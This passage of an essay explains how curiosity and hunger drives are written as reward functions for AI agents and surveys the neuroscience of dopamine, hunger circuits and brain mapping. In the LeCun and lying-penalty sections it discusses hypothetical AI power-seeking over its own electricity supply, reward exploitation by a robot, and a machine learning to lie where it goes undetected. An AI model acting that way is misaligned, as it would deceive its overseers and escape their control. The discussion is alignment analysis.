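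Schmidhuber also argues that building in curiosity by hand saves computing time. A theoretically ideal learner would discover for itself that exploration is useful, but it might need an enormous amount of computation to do so. He sets aside the possibility that curiosity is harmful and can "kill the cat."

### Reward for novelty

A program can also reward exploration by counting visits. If an agent has been in a place n times, the program can give a reward of 1/√n for the next visit, so that the reward is 1 after one visit, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after a hundred. This works on a small grid, but a camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count would stay at one.

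Random network distillation, the method that Burda and colleagues introduced, gives a rough count for things that are merely similar. It uses two networks. The first, f, has random weights that never change, and it turns each image into a list of meaningless numbers. The second, f̂, learns from the agent's experience to reproduce those numbers. The reward is its error:

r_curiosity = ‖f̂(image) − f(image)‖²

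If the agent has seen many images like the current one, the second network has been trained on similar images and its error is small. In a test with handwritten digits, Burda and colleagues trained the second network on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit it was trained on, the smaller its error on new images of the digit.

The numbers are of no use to the agent, but the first network always produces the same ones for a given image. The second network can therefore learn the first network's response to a picture of a coin, even though the outcome of a coin toss is random. In principle, a very good learner could reproduce the first network perfectly on every possible image, and the reward would vanish even for new things, but ordinary training doesn't generalise that well.

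The average scores below come from six Atari games in which rewards are hard to find. All the agents also received the game's own score as a reward.

| Game | With random network bonus | With prediction-error bonus | With no bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
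| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The result for Montezuma's Revenge drew the most attention, because the method beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. It needed far more practice than a person would. Most experiments used 1.97 billion frames, about a year of continuous play at 60 frames a second. In Pitfall! no method found any positive reward.

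The agent also rarely completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. The level has four keys and six doors, each key works once, and the last room is behind two locked doors. A player has to skip two easier doors, and the points for opening them, to have keys left for the last two. Novelty a few steps away is enough to make an agent pick up an object or enter a room, but it wasn't enough to make this agent save a key for much later.

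Burda and colleagues also noticed that once the agent had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, it often began to interact with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, moved in between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that such moments remain novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past. An observer who didn't know the reward function might conclude that somebody had programmed the agent to like risk.

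### What the curiosity programmers knew

All these algorithms draw partly on psychology. Pathak and colleagues start from the concept of intrinsic motivation and the example of a three-year-old who needs no prize to enjoy a playground. Schmidhuber names the child psychologist Jean Piaget as a forerunner. Piaget described how children fit new experiences into their existing schemas and change the schemas when the experiences don't fit. Schmidhuber considers this description too informal to turn into a program, so he had to supply the mathematics himself.

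The algorithms take almost nothing from neuroscience. In 2008, nearly two decades after his first curious program, Schmidhuber remarked that people hardly understood the neural machinery of humans. He suggested testing his theory with brain studies. These algorithms are stronger evidence than the chess program against the strong reading of the claim, because curiosity is a drive that animals also have and what it seeks isn't defined by the rules of any one game.

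How this case bears on the middle reading depends on which mechanism that reading means. The programmers thoroughly understood the reward code and the learning algorithm, but they didn't know how the trained network chose its actions and didn't need to. The evidence for the weak reading, which is about prediction, is mixed. Researchers predicted the noisy TV from the formula alone, before anyone built one, but people discovered the games with skulls only by watching the agent.

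### Hunger as distance from a set point

Curiosity is an unusual drive in that it has no natural point of satisfaction. Hunger has one, and Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give it a formula. They describe the body's state as a list of quantities, such as glucose and temperature, each with a set point, the level at which it ought to be. The drive D measures how far the state is from the set points:

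D = (|gap₁|ⁿ + |gap₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Each gap is the difference between a quantity and its set point, and n and m are constants that determine how steeply the drive rises. The reward for anything that happens is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

For example, if n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single quantity is the square of the gap. In this example, the set point for energy is 10 and a meal adds 3.

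| Energy before the meal | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 7 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 13 | 0 | 9 | −9 |

The same meal is three times as rewarding to a very hungry animal as to a slightly hungry one, and it is a punishment to a full one. If the very hungry animal is also 6 units short of water, the drive is √(6⁴ + 6⁴) = 50.9 before the meal and √(3⁴ + 6⁴) = 37.1 after it, so the reward drops from 27 to 13.8. Animals do behave as if food were more rewarding when they are hungrier, and the formula also matches evidence that an unrelated need makes food less rewarding.

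The Psi agents described earlier had similar needs, but their programmers also wrote the plans and the rule for choosing among them. Here the programmer writes only the score, and the agent has to learn where food is and how to get it.

Unless later rewards count for less, the formula has a surprising flaw. Adding up the undiscounted rewards gives

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … = D₀ − D_end

so that only the start and the end matter. An animal at energy 7 could let itself fall to 4 and then eat its way back to 7. It would lose 27 and gain 27, which makes the episode as good as never having gone hungry. If each later step counts for 0.9 of the one before, the total is −27 + 0.9 × 27 = −2.7, and the detour has a cost. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps the body closest to its set points over time.

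The agent can also learn to act before a gap opens. In an older experiment, researchers gave animals a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the researchers presented the cue without the ethanol, the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could respond to the cue by warming itself or do nothing. The agent learned to warm itself in advance, even though its reward function measured only the change in the temperature gap and had no term for the cue.

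The theory is a hypothesis about how the brain system that regulates the body might work with the one that learns from reward. It also draws on drive-reduction theory, an older idea in psychology that outcomes are rewarding because they meet bodily needs. But the formula needs only a reading and a target, so an engineer could apply it to a robot's battery without knowing any of this. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* combines this kind of reward with deep neural networks to model eating.

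The formula depends on an accurate reading. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate a meal's effect from its taste and smell, and that a wrong estimate could explain why very palatable food leads to overeating. A robot with a faulty battery gauge could make the same kind of mistake.

### LeCun's intrinsic cost and the "Era of Experience"

If designers can write curiosity and hunger, they might try to write a whole set of drives. The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed this in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. His design has an "intrinsic cost" module that takes the current or predicted state of the world and returns a single number for the agent's discomfort. The agent plans its actions to keep this number low over the long run, using a separate critic that learns to predict it. Programmers fix the cost module in advance, and neither learning nor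 outsiders can change it. LeCun regards this as a protection against drift towards bad behaviour.

LeCun lists many things the module might contain. Discomfort would rise with damaging forces, extreme heat or a low battery. It would fall when a legged robot stood up, met a new situation, was with people or perceived that people nearby were joyful. He compares the module's role to that of the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, but doesn't copy any of its circuits. Some of the items are sensor readings that an engineer could code quickly, while others, such as other people's joy, need a recogniser.

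Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects to both kinds. A capable machine with even a simple battery check could infer that people might not recharge it, which would give it a reason to persuade them to do so or to secure a source of electricity that doesn't depend on them. Pain and curiosity would give it similar reasons to seek control over its circumstances. Byrnes thinks leaving out these three drives would not be enough, because curiosity may be essential to learning and many useful goals also give a machine reasons to seek power.

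The social drives are supposed to counteract this, but LeCun's paper doesn't specify how to code them, so Byrnes tries to fill in the details. People would watch the robot's video and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether someone nearby is experiencing joy and whether someone is in pain. The programmers would train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, freeze it, and put it in the module. Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people into beds and gives them heroin until they praise it constantly. The frozen network might rate that scene very highly on every question.

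The scheme works only if the frozen network correctly scores scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic correctly evaluates plans unlike any the robot has tried. The robot's search for low discomfort will tend to find the mistakes in both. In another of Byrnes's examples, the robot edits films of happy people and discovers a texture to which the network mistakenly gives very high scores. Byrnes admits that the scheme is his own reconstruction and that LeCun may have meant something else. He also accepts that drives towards kindness are possible in principle, since most human brains have them, but he objects that nobody has written the code for them.

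*The Era of Experience*, a 2025 paper by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Rich Sutton, proposes adjusting the reward function to the user's goals instead of fixing one set of drives. If a user wanted to get fitter, for example, the system might reward an AI according to some combination of the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and change the combination if the user was unhappy with the result. This approach needs no theory of human drives. Byrnes replies that a clever method of choosing among reward functions is useless if every available function leads to dangerous behaviour. He agrees that designers would have to tune the strength of different drives by trial and error, but only once they have a family of reward functions that contains some good ones.

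He thinks even these proposals are better than most of the field's work, because they at least address the question. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He finds a similar imbalance in the neuroscience that AI researchers read. He therefore wants a field devoted to reward functions that would make a powerful AI care about people, and adds that a proof that none exist would be valuable too. A commenter on the post extends the complaint to language models, saying that researchers mostly study the few training schemes already in use and seldom compare reward functions.

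### A penalty for lying

Byrnes offers one hint of why the problem is hard. A negative reward for lying, which sounds like a good idea, is the same code as a negative reward for getting caught lying, which sounds like a bad one, because the program can subtract points only for lies that something detects.

Suppose the bird machine earns 2 points for each new species it reports, and loses 10 if its owner's records show the report is false. If the owner catches half of all false reports at random, a false report is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −4 points on average, and the machine should learn not to make them. Now suppose the owner can check every daytime report but no nighttime ones. A machine that falsely reports new owl species at night earns 2 points each time and is never penalized, so it will outscore a machine that makes only true reports, even if the penalty is raised to 1,000 points.

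One possible reply relies on the difference between reward and value. A machine that has lost points for many detected lies might learn to assign a low value to lying in general, and so never try it at night, when it would go undetected. This can happen, and people who were punished for lying as children sometimes become honest adults. Byrnes expects further training to undo it, because each undetected lie that earns reward teaches the machine to distinguish the two cases. The reply is stronger where false reports bring no extra reward, since training then doesn't reinforce them.

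A more promising answer is to let the reward depend on what happens inside the agent. Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it judges only outward behaviour and its effects, and he names curiosity as one of the few exceptions in the standard literature. The curiosity reward depends on the agent's own prediction error, which no observer in the park could see. The program can easily read that error because the programmer defined the prediction and knows where it is stored. To penalise undetected lies in the same way, the programmer would have to find a signal in a trained network that shows when the network is asserting something it represents as false, and training does not label such a signal. Some understanding of the new mind's internal workings would help here, which is consistent with the middle reading.

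### An appetite for novelty and an interest in birds

A programmer can write a general drive for novelty before the machine has learned anything, because every quantity in the formula exists from the start. The first prediction will be bad and the features may be random numbers, but the program can still calculate the difference between the predicted features and the observed ones.

A machine with this reward might study birds if they were the most surprising things around, but it would lose its reason to study them as they became familiar. Pathak and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a curious agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and then let it continue learning on the third. The agent covered an average distance of 319 on the third level before this further training, and only 97 after it. It had reached an obstacle it couldn't pass, and because everything before the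 obstacle was already predictable, it got almost no reward and its skills decayed.

Their method might even work against an interest in birds, because it tends to discard whatever the agent neither controls nor is affected by. That includes a heron across a lake as well as leaves in a breeze.

To make the curiosity specific, the programmer could multiply it by a recogniser's estimate, B, of how likely it is that the image contains a bird, and add a small constant so that the interest doesn't fade:

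r = B(image) × (0.1 + novelty)

An unfamiliar heron with B = 0.95 and a novelty of 0.8 gives a reward of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. A mallard the machine has seen a thousand times has almost no novelty but still gives about 0.095. A litter bin as unfamiliar as the heron, with B = 0.02, gives 0.018. This is a fair sketch of a lasting interest in birds, because it rewards both looking at them and learning more about them.

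The formula does not guarantee that the machine will come to value birds rather than ponds, and a plastic heron may score as well as a real one. The formula also depends on B, so someone has to train the recogniser before the reward function can run. By contrast, the novelty term works unchanged in a park, a maze or an Atari game.

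## How brains produce wanting, and how much of it is known

A newborn animal has drives before it has concepts, so its brain must contain something that acts like a hand-written reward function. Neuroscientists know much more about how brains learn from reward than about how brains determine what is rewarding. Most of what they know about learning from reward concerns dopamine, a chemical that a small group of midbrain cells releases across large parts of the brain.

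### The dopamine prediction error

By the 1990s several findings linked dopamine to reward. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong its effects, and rats will press a bar to send current into the dopamine pathways, often choosing this over food or sex. To find out what dopamine cells signal, researchers recorded individual cells in monkeys that were learning to touch a lever when a light came on. A correct touch earned a drop of fruit juice.

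*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reports that at first most of the cells fired a burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on, and the juice no longer had any effect. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells fired less than usual exactly when the juice would have arrived.

Schultz and colleagues noticed that a formula from machine learning gives the same pattern:

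δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) and V(next) are the learner's estimates of value now and at the next moment, r is the reward received in between, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The result, δ, is called the temporal-difference error, or reward prediction error. It is positive when things turn out better than the learner predicted and negative when they turn out worse. The learner corrects its estimate by adding a fraction of δ to V(now).

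Suppose the light comes on, the monkey waits one step, and juice worth 10 arrives. Suppose also that γ is 0.9 and that each error moves the estimate by half the size of the error. Because the light comes on at unpredictable times, the value of the moment before it stays at about 0.

On the first trial every value is 0, so the juice produces an error of 10 and the value of the wait rises to 5. On the second trial the step from the light to the wait produces an error of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which gives the light a value of 2.25, and the juice produces an error of only 5. On the third trial the light produces its first error, of about 2 (0.9 × 2.25). After many trials the wait has a value of 10 and the light has a value of 9.

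| | Light comes on | Monkey waits | Juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 | 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| After learning | 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| After learning, no juice | 8.1 | 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 |

The formula also explains an older result called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and experimenters then add a sound to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. The rat already expects the food when it sees the light, so the food produces no error to learn from.

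*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts how other laboratories have since found similar signals in other species and with other recording methods. It also describes a test of cause and effect, in which Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine cells during a blocking experiment. The rats then learned about the added cue, as they should if a burst of dopamine acts as an error signal.

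Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto had introduced this method of learning in the 1980s, about a decade before anyone matched it to the dopamine cells. This counts against the strong reading of the claim, although Sutton and Barto did draw on psychologists' studies of how animals learn to predict.

### Disputes over what dopamine signals

Only 55 to 80% of the recorded cells behaved this way, and later work has found dopamine cells with quite different patterns of activity. The match is closest in cells that project to the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front half of the brain, and the sharpest recent dispute is about those cells.

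Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that when a reward arrives, an animal looks back through its memory for cues that preceded rewards more often than chance would predict. In their model, called ANCCR, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. Suppose an animal hears ten tones, each followed by a drop of sugar water, and gets ten more drops without a tone. Sugar water follows every tone, but an animal looking backwards from the drops would find that a tone preceded only half of them.

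The two theories usually make similar predictions, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which the predictions differ. In one, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random, every 12 seconds on average. According to the prediction-error theory, the first drops should produce the largest response, which should shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar water in that place. Instead, the response grew in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so a growing taste for sugar doesn't explain the result.

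In another test, the researchers permanently lengthened the delay between a tone and its reward from 3 seconds to 9. The response to the tone did not change significantly, though it should have fallen because later rewards count for less. There was also no dip at 3 seconds, when the reward used to arrive.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, defended the older theory. They trained mice to expect water 75% of the time after a certain odour. They then gave one group extra water without warning, and another group the same extra water after a different odour. In both groups the chance of water was 75% after the first odour and 50% otherwise. A backward-looking measure was also the same for both groups. But the mice given extra water without warning licked less at the first odour and had a much weaker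 dopamine response to it. In the mice whose extra water followed a different odour, licking held steady and the dopamine response fell by less.

Temporal-difference learning can account for this if the time between trials has a value. Unannounced water makes that time more valuable, so the odour improves on it less. In the monkey example, if the moments before the light were worth 4 instead of 0, the light would produce an error of 0.9 × 9 − 4 = 4.1 instead of 8.1. The explanation depends on how the model divides up the time between trials, and in the simplest version of the theory, that time has no value. Qian and colleagues designed a suitable division by hand, then found that a neural network trained on temporal-difference errors developed a similar one.

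Supporters of the backward-looking theory replied in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) that mice might treat two odours that both come before water as roughly equivalent. Every drop of cued water would then still follow a familiar kind of odour, which would protect the first odour in ANCCR as well.

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, reported a result that both sides now have to explain. Mice that heard a tone and got sugar water about once a minute needed 94 trials to learn the connection, while mice that had one trial every ten minutes needed 8.8, so both groups learned in about the same total time. Standard temporal-difference learning doesn't predict that mice would learn ten times as much from each trial when the trials are further apart.

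The team also rewarded some mice on only half the trials. These mice developed a dopamine response to the tone after about 25 unrewarded trials, but took about 107 to develop a dip when the reward was missing. In the standard theory, both responses come from the same learned value and should develop together. Burke and colleagues accept that adding a variable learning rate to the standard theory could make it fit the spacing result, but they consider that ad hoc. Several of them also worked on the 2022 study, so the two papers are less independent than papers from rival laboratories would be.

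The simplest version of the 1997 theory seems to be wrong, though more elaborate versions may survive. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the temporal-difference framework substantially or to abandon it. In October 2026, *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper on teaching autistic learners, said the interpretation of dopamine signals as prediction errors was still "under active revision." Even supporters such as Campbell, Ra and colleagues wrote in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) that the mechanism by which dopamine would carry out this kind of learning remained unknown.

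### Wanting and liking

Some dopamine activity looks more like motivation than a teaching signal. Researchers found in 2013 that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, when there should be no prediction error. A modified prediction-error theory can explain this ramp if value rises steeply enough near the goal. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* complicates this explanation, because in its experiment the ramps depended on the time between trials and not on the delay before the reward.

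The neuroscientist Kent Berridge had already argued, from different evidence, that dopamine has a direct role in motivation. He separates wanting a reward (being drawn to it and willing to work for it) from liking it (the pleasure of having it). He measures liking in animals by their facial reactions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one.

In 1989 Berridge and his colleagues studied rats after a toxin had destroyed most of their dopamine cells. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but with sugar water in their mouths they licked their lips as much as normal rats. They apparently still liked food but no longer wanted it. In later work, mutant mice with unusually high dopamine levels ran faster towards a sweet reward but made no more pleasure responses when they tasted it. Opioids do increase those responses in rats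 when they act on a spot of about a cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens.

Lip-licking is an indirect measure, and a rat might feel pleasure that its face doesn't show. Still, wanting and pleasure can clearly vary separately, which matters to anyone who hopes to build an interest into a machine. The bird machine needs something like wanting if it is to look for herons. It may or may not also need to enjoy them, and a reward function that returns a single number doesn't distinguish wanting from enjoyment.

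Wanting can also change before an animal learns anything new. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that when a certain lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats kept away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that induced a salt shortage, which these rats had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted salt while short of it.

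A learner that stored only one value for the lever would still have avoided it. Keramati and Gutkin's formula defines reward as the reduction of a bodily need. This would make the salt rewarding once the rats had tasted it, but doesn't by itself explain why they approached the lever beforehand. The rats' brains must have combined a memory of what the lever predicted with current information about what the body lacked.

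### Where the reward comes from

In the temporal-difference formula, the reward r is an input. Schultz and colleagues list "access to a measure of reward value" among the things a brain would need to calculate the error. They don't explain how the brain obtains that measure, and they note that in an engineered system the designer's goals determine it. In the worked example, the juice's value of 10 was arbitrary.

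The rival theory has the same gap, because Jeong and colleagues assume that some stimuli are innately meaningful and explain only how other stimuli become meaningful by causing those. Whichever theory of dopamine is right, it will explain how a thirsty monkey comes to value a light, but not why juice is rewarding to a monkey and a magnet isn't. An engineer with a perfect theory of dopamine could give the bird machine an excellent way of learning from reward, but would still have to decide what to reward.

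### Hunger, from the blood to the bite

Hunger is one of the few drives that neuroscientists can trace most of the way from the body to behaviour. Fat cells release the hormone leptin, roughly in proportion to the body's fat stores. The stomach releases another hormone, ghrelin, mainly when it is empty. Both travel in the blood to the arcuate nucleus, a small area at the base of the hypothalamus where the barrier between blood and brain is unusually leaky.

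The arcuate nucleus contains several thousand cells called AgRP neurons, after a signalling molecule they make. Ghrelin makes them more active and leptin makes them less active, so they fire most when the stomach is empty and fat reserves are low. AgRP neurons increase appetite, while neighbouring cells called POMC neurons suppress it over hours. The two groups act on many of the same targets. POMC neurons release a substance that reduces eating by activating a receptor, and the AgRP molecule blocks that receptor.

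Activity in the AgRP neurons has several effects at once, some of which Byrnes lists in *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, a post in his series on brain-like AI, last revised in January 2026. This activity produces the feeling of hunger, starts rewarding the animal for getting food, holds back fertility and growth, and reduces sensitivity to pain. The hungry animal then searches for food, works harder for it and takes more risks to get it.

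Human genetics supports this account. A few children are born without a working gene for leptin, so their brains receive no signal that the body has any fat. They are intensely hungry almost from birth and become severely obese, and leptin injections reduce their appetite. Experiments in mice also support the account, because switching on the AgRP neurons makes a well-fed mouse start to eat.

In 2015, a team led by Zachary Knight at the University of California, San Francisco, recorded the AgRP neurons of hungry mice while offering them food. The neurons fell quiet within seconds of the mouse seeing and smelling the food, before the first bite. If the mouse couldn't reach the food, they soon became active again. Until then, many researchers had thought of the cells as a kind of fuel gauge, as the evidence above suggests. Later experiments showed that calories in the gut are needed to keep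 the neurons quiet, and that food without calories silences them only briefly.

The cells therefore seem to respond to the body's expected needs as well as its current ones, much as the animals in the ethanol experiment learned to warm themselves before their temperature fell. This makes it puzzling that a mouse goes on eating after its hunger neurons have gone quiet. One likely explanation is that the neurons also release neuropeptide Y, a slow-acting molecule whose effects outlast the firing.

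Researchers still disagree about how much hunger works as a discomfort that eating relieves and how much it works by making food more attractive. These would be different reward functions, since the first would reward quieting an unpleasant signal and the second would multiply the reward for a taste. Nobody has written down the rule that turns the activity of the AgRP neurons, the taste of a mouthful and the state of the gut into a quantity that trains the rest of the brain.

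An engineer could copy much of this without knowing any more. The same idea would work in a robot, with a signal to recharge that falls when the charger comes into view and rises again if the plug doesn't fit. It might even stop the robot from overcharging. But this brain circuit concerns one nutritional need, and finding it took decades of work by people who already knew what hunger was for.

### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

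Byrnes has proposed a general account of the brain that would include hunger. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. He holds that its output is useless at birth and becomes useful only through learning. The steering subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. In his account, the genome builds specific rules into it, such as "when I'm cold, get goosebumps", and it sends the signals that train the learning subsystem.

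According to this hypothesis, a squirrel and a person have broadly similar learning algorithms and end up with different interests because their steering subsystems reward different things. A squirrel's might reward burying nuts, and a person's might reward high social status. Byrnes calls this oversimplified.

He supports the division by arguing that a genome can't specify in advance which cells in the cortex will learn to represent a particular thing. For example, a dark shape that expands in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a bird of prey, and mice have an innate circuit that makes them run from it. The visual cortex may well learn to represent such shapes, but because the genome can't specify which cells will do so, it has to specify a separate, cruder detector. Mammals do have a second visual system, the superior colliculus in the midbrain. Fruit flies have a similar arrangement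 for smell, with one pathway to a region that learns and another to a region that Byrnes regards as innate. The programmer of the bird machine had the same difficulty when looking for "bird" among 4,096 unlabelled numbers.

Another argument comes from cell types. In a 2023 Nature paper cited by Asterisk, Fei Chen and colleagues catalogued the cells of the mouse brain by which genes they use. They found a disproportionate number of the distinct types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if the steering subsystem contains many separate hand-built rules and the learning subsystem repeats one general design. For a second atlas published the same year, Yao and colleagues at the Allen Institute sorted about four million mouse cells into 5,322 groups. They also found more types in the lower parts of the brain, though these were more alike than the types in the upper parts.

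The atlases are consistent with Byrnes's hypothesis but are only a weak test of it. The brainstem also controls breathing, heartbeat, swallowing and eye movements, which might need many kinds of cell whether or not it trains the cortex. The number of types depends partly on how finely researchers divide them, and you can't tell what a cell does just from a difference in gene use.

Some research on particular circuits gives more direct evidence about the hypothesis. Asterisk reports that Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified cells in the mouse hypothalamus involved in loneliness. These circuits help make isolation unpleasant for a mouse and increase its contact with other mice when it rejoins them. This social drive is structured quite like hunger. The magazine also notes that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each serving its own compartment of the learning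 region, which fits Byrnes's view that the steering subsystem sends many training signals rather than just one reward.

Byrnes calls the "triune brain" theory rubbish, though the division resembles it. In that old theory, mammals added an emotional brain and then a rational one on top of a reptile's. The earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three supposed layers, and Byrnes thinks they had a simple learner and a simple steering system from the start. In his account, mainly the learner grew. The telencephalon, which largely overlaps with the learner, takes up 22% of a frog's brain, 51% of a chicken's and 87% of a person's.

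Byrnes assumes that the learning subsystem does reinforcement learning, among other things. Some neuroscientists doubt this, partly because animals learn a great deal without reward. In the rat experiments in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), artificial bursts of dopamine helped the animals learn which event followed which, but did not make the preceding cues valuable. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as reward. A signal that tracks both is closer to an error signal for a world model than for a value function.

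The neuroscientist Karl Friston goes further and does without reward. In his theory, active inference, a brain predicts its own sensations and acts to make the predictions come true. A hungry animal eats because it is built to expect to be well fed. But something still has to determine which expectations the animal is born with, and which of them it revises rather than acts to fulfill. The disagreement over reinforcement learning is therefore mostly about how the learner works, and the innate part remains to be explained under either theory.

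Byrnes studies the brain for ideas, but he expects a general AI to need only a few of the drives humans have, probably including curiosity early in training. Beyond those, he thinks developers could give it drives unlike any animal's, such as one to increase a company's bank balance, and he considers this likely unless people work to prevent it. His theory therefore doesn't support the strong reading of the claim.

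### How far wiring maps go

If genes build the drives into circuits, we might look for them in a complete wiring diagram of the brain, called a connectome. To make one, researchers cut a brain into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and use computers to trace every cell from slice to slice.

In 1986, John White and colleagues published the first map of a whole nervous system's neurons and connections, that of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium, an international group of laboratories, published the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, tracing about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections in a female. In 2025, other teams released maps that cover both the brain and the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings. One of these maps, of a male, contains about 166,000 neurons.

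In mammals, the maps still cover only fragments. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million connections. The researchers had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched films. The whole mouse brain is roughly 500 times as large. If Byrnes is right, the visual cortex is also an unpromising place to look for a drive, because he puts the visual cortex in the part of the brain that learns.

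A wiring map can support predictions. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly map into a computer model. They gave every neuron the same simple electrical behaviour and based the strength of each connection on the number of contacts between the two neurons. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model also correctly identified other neurons that take part in feeding.

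However, the model did not include hunger, an internal state that changes what the same circuit does. A real fly that has just eaten often ignores sugar that a starving fly would drink at once, even though both have essentially the same wiring. Similarly, a hungry worm will cross a repellent barrier to reach the smell of food, while a well-fed one usually turns back.

Much of this change comes from chemicals that spread beyond the mapped connections. Neurons release peptides and other substances that drift through the surrounding tissue and affect any cell with the right receptor. Neuropeptide Y and the AgRP molecule work partly this way, and leptin arrives in the blood. A diagram of the arcuate nucleus without these molecules would show the hunger neurons and their contacts, but not what makes them fire or why their effects last.

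In 2023, 37 years after White's map, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering more than 20,000 pairs. The responses often differed from what the wiring would suggest, and some signals travelled outside the connections. Even in an animal with so few neurons, the map didn't fully show how they affect each other.

Even knowing when a dopamine cell fires may not be enough to predict how much dopamine it releases. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens can follow an animal's changing expectations of reward while the firing of the midbrain cells that supply the dopamine stays the same, apparently because other cells near the point of release control the amount.

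### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked whether the usual methods of neuroscience would let researchers understand a brain if they had its complete wiring and could record every cell. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied those methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles. They chose it because engineers already know exactly how it works, so they could check the results.

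"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" simulated a chip's roughly 3,500 transistors while it started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The researchers had a perfect wiring diagram and could record every transistor at every instant, far more than anyone has for a brain.

One method, modeled on studies of brain damage, was to disable the transistors one at a time and check which games still started. Some transistors were essential for Donkey Kong but not for the other two games. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might have concluded that these transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. In fact, each does an elementary job, such as part of an addition, that Donkey Kong happened to need during the test and the other games didn't.

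Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen. Some followed it closely, though engineers know that these transistors have no direct role in brightness. They then analysed the wiring, the average activity of whole regions and the statistical influence of one region on another. They found plenty of structure in the data, but none of it explained how the chip processes information.

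Comparing a brain to a microprocessor is unfair in some respects. The chip is a general-purpose machine whose behaviour depends on the program it is running, and its transistors are nearly all alike. Neuroscientists also choose their experiments with a hypothesis in mind. The hunger circuit is the best evidence against the study's conclusion, since researchers found it with much the same methods of recording and damaging cells. However, the AgRP neurons carry a distinctive molecular label, and researchers already knew what a hunger circuit would have to do, which made the task easier. If the steering subsystem consists of many such specialised cells, these methods may work better on drives than on the cortex.

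The study supports Marr's view that data about the parts of a system do not explain it without an idea of what the parts are computing. Even a complete recording of a brain would therefore not satisfy the condition "until science knows how brains implement motivation".

### The brain's own reward function

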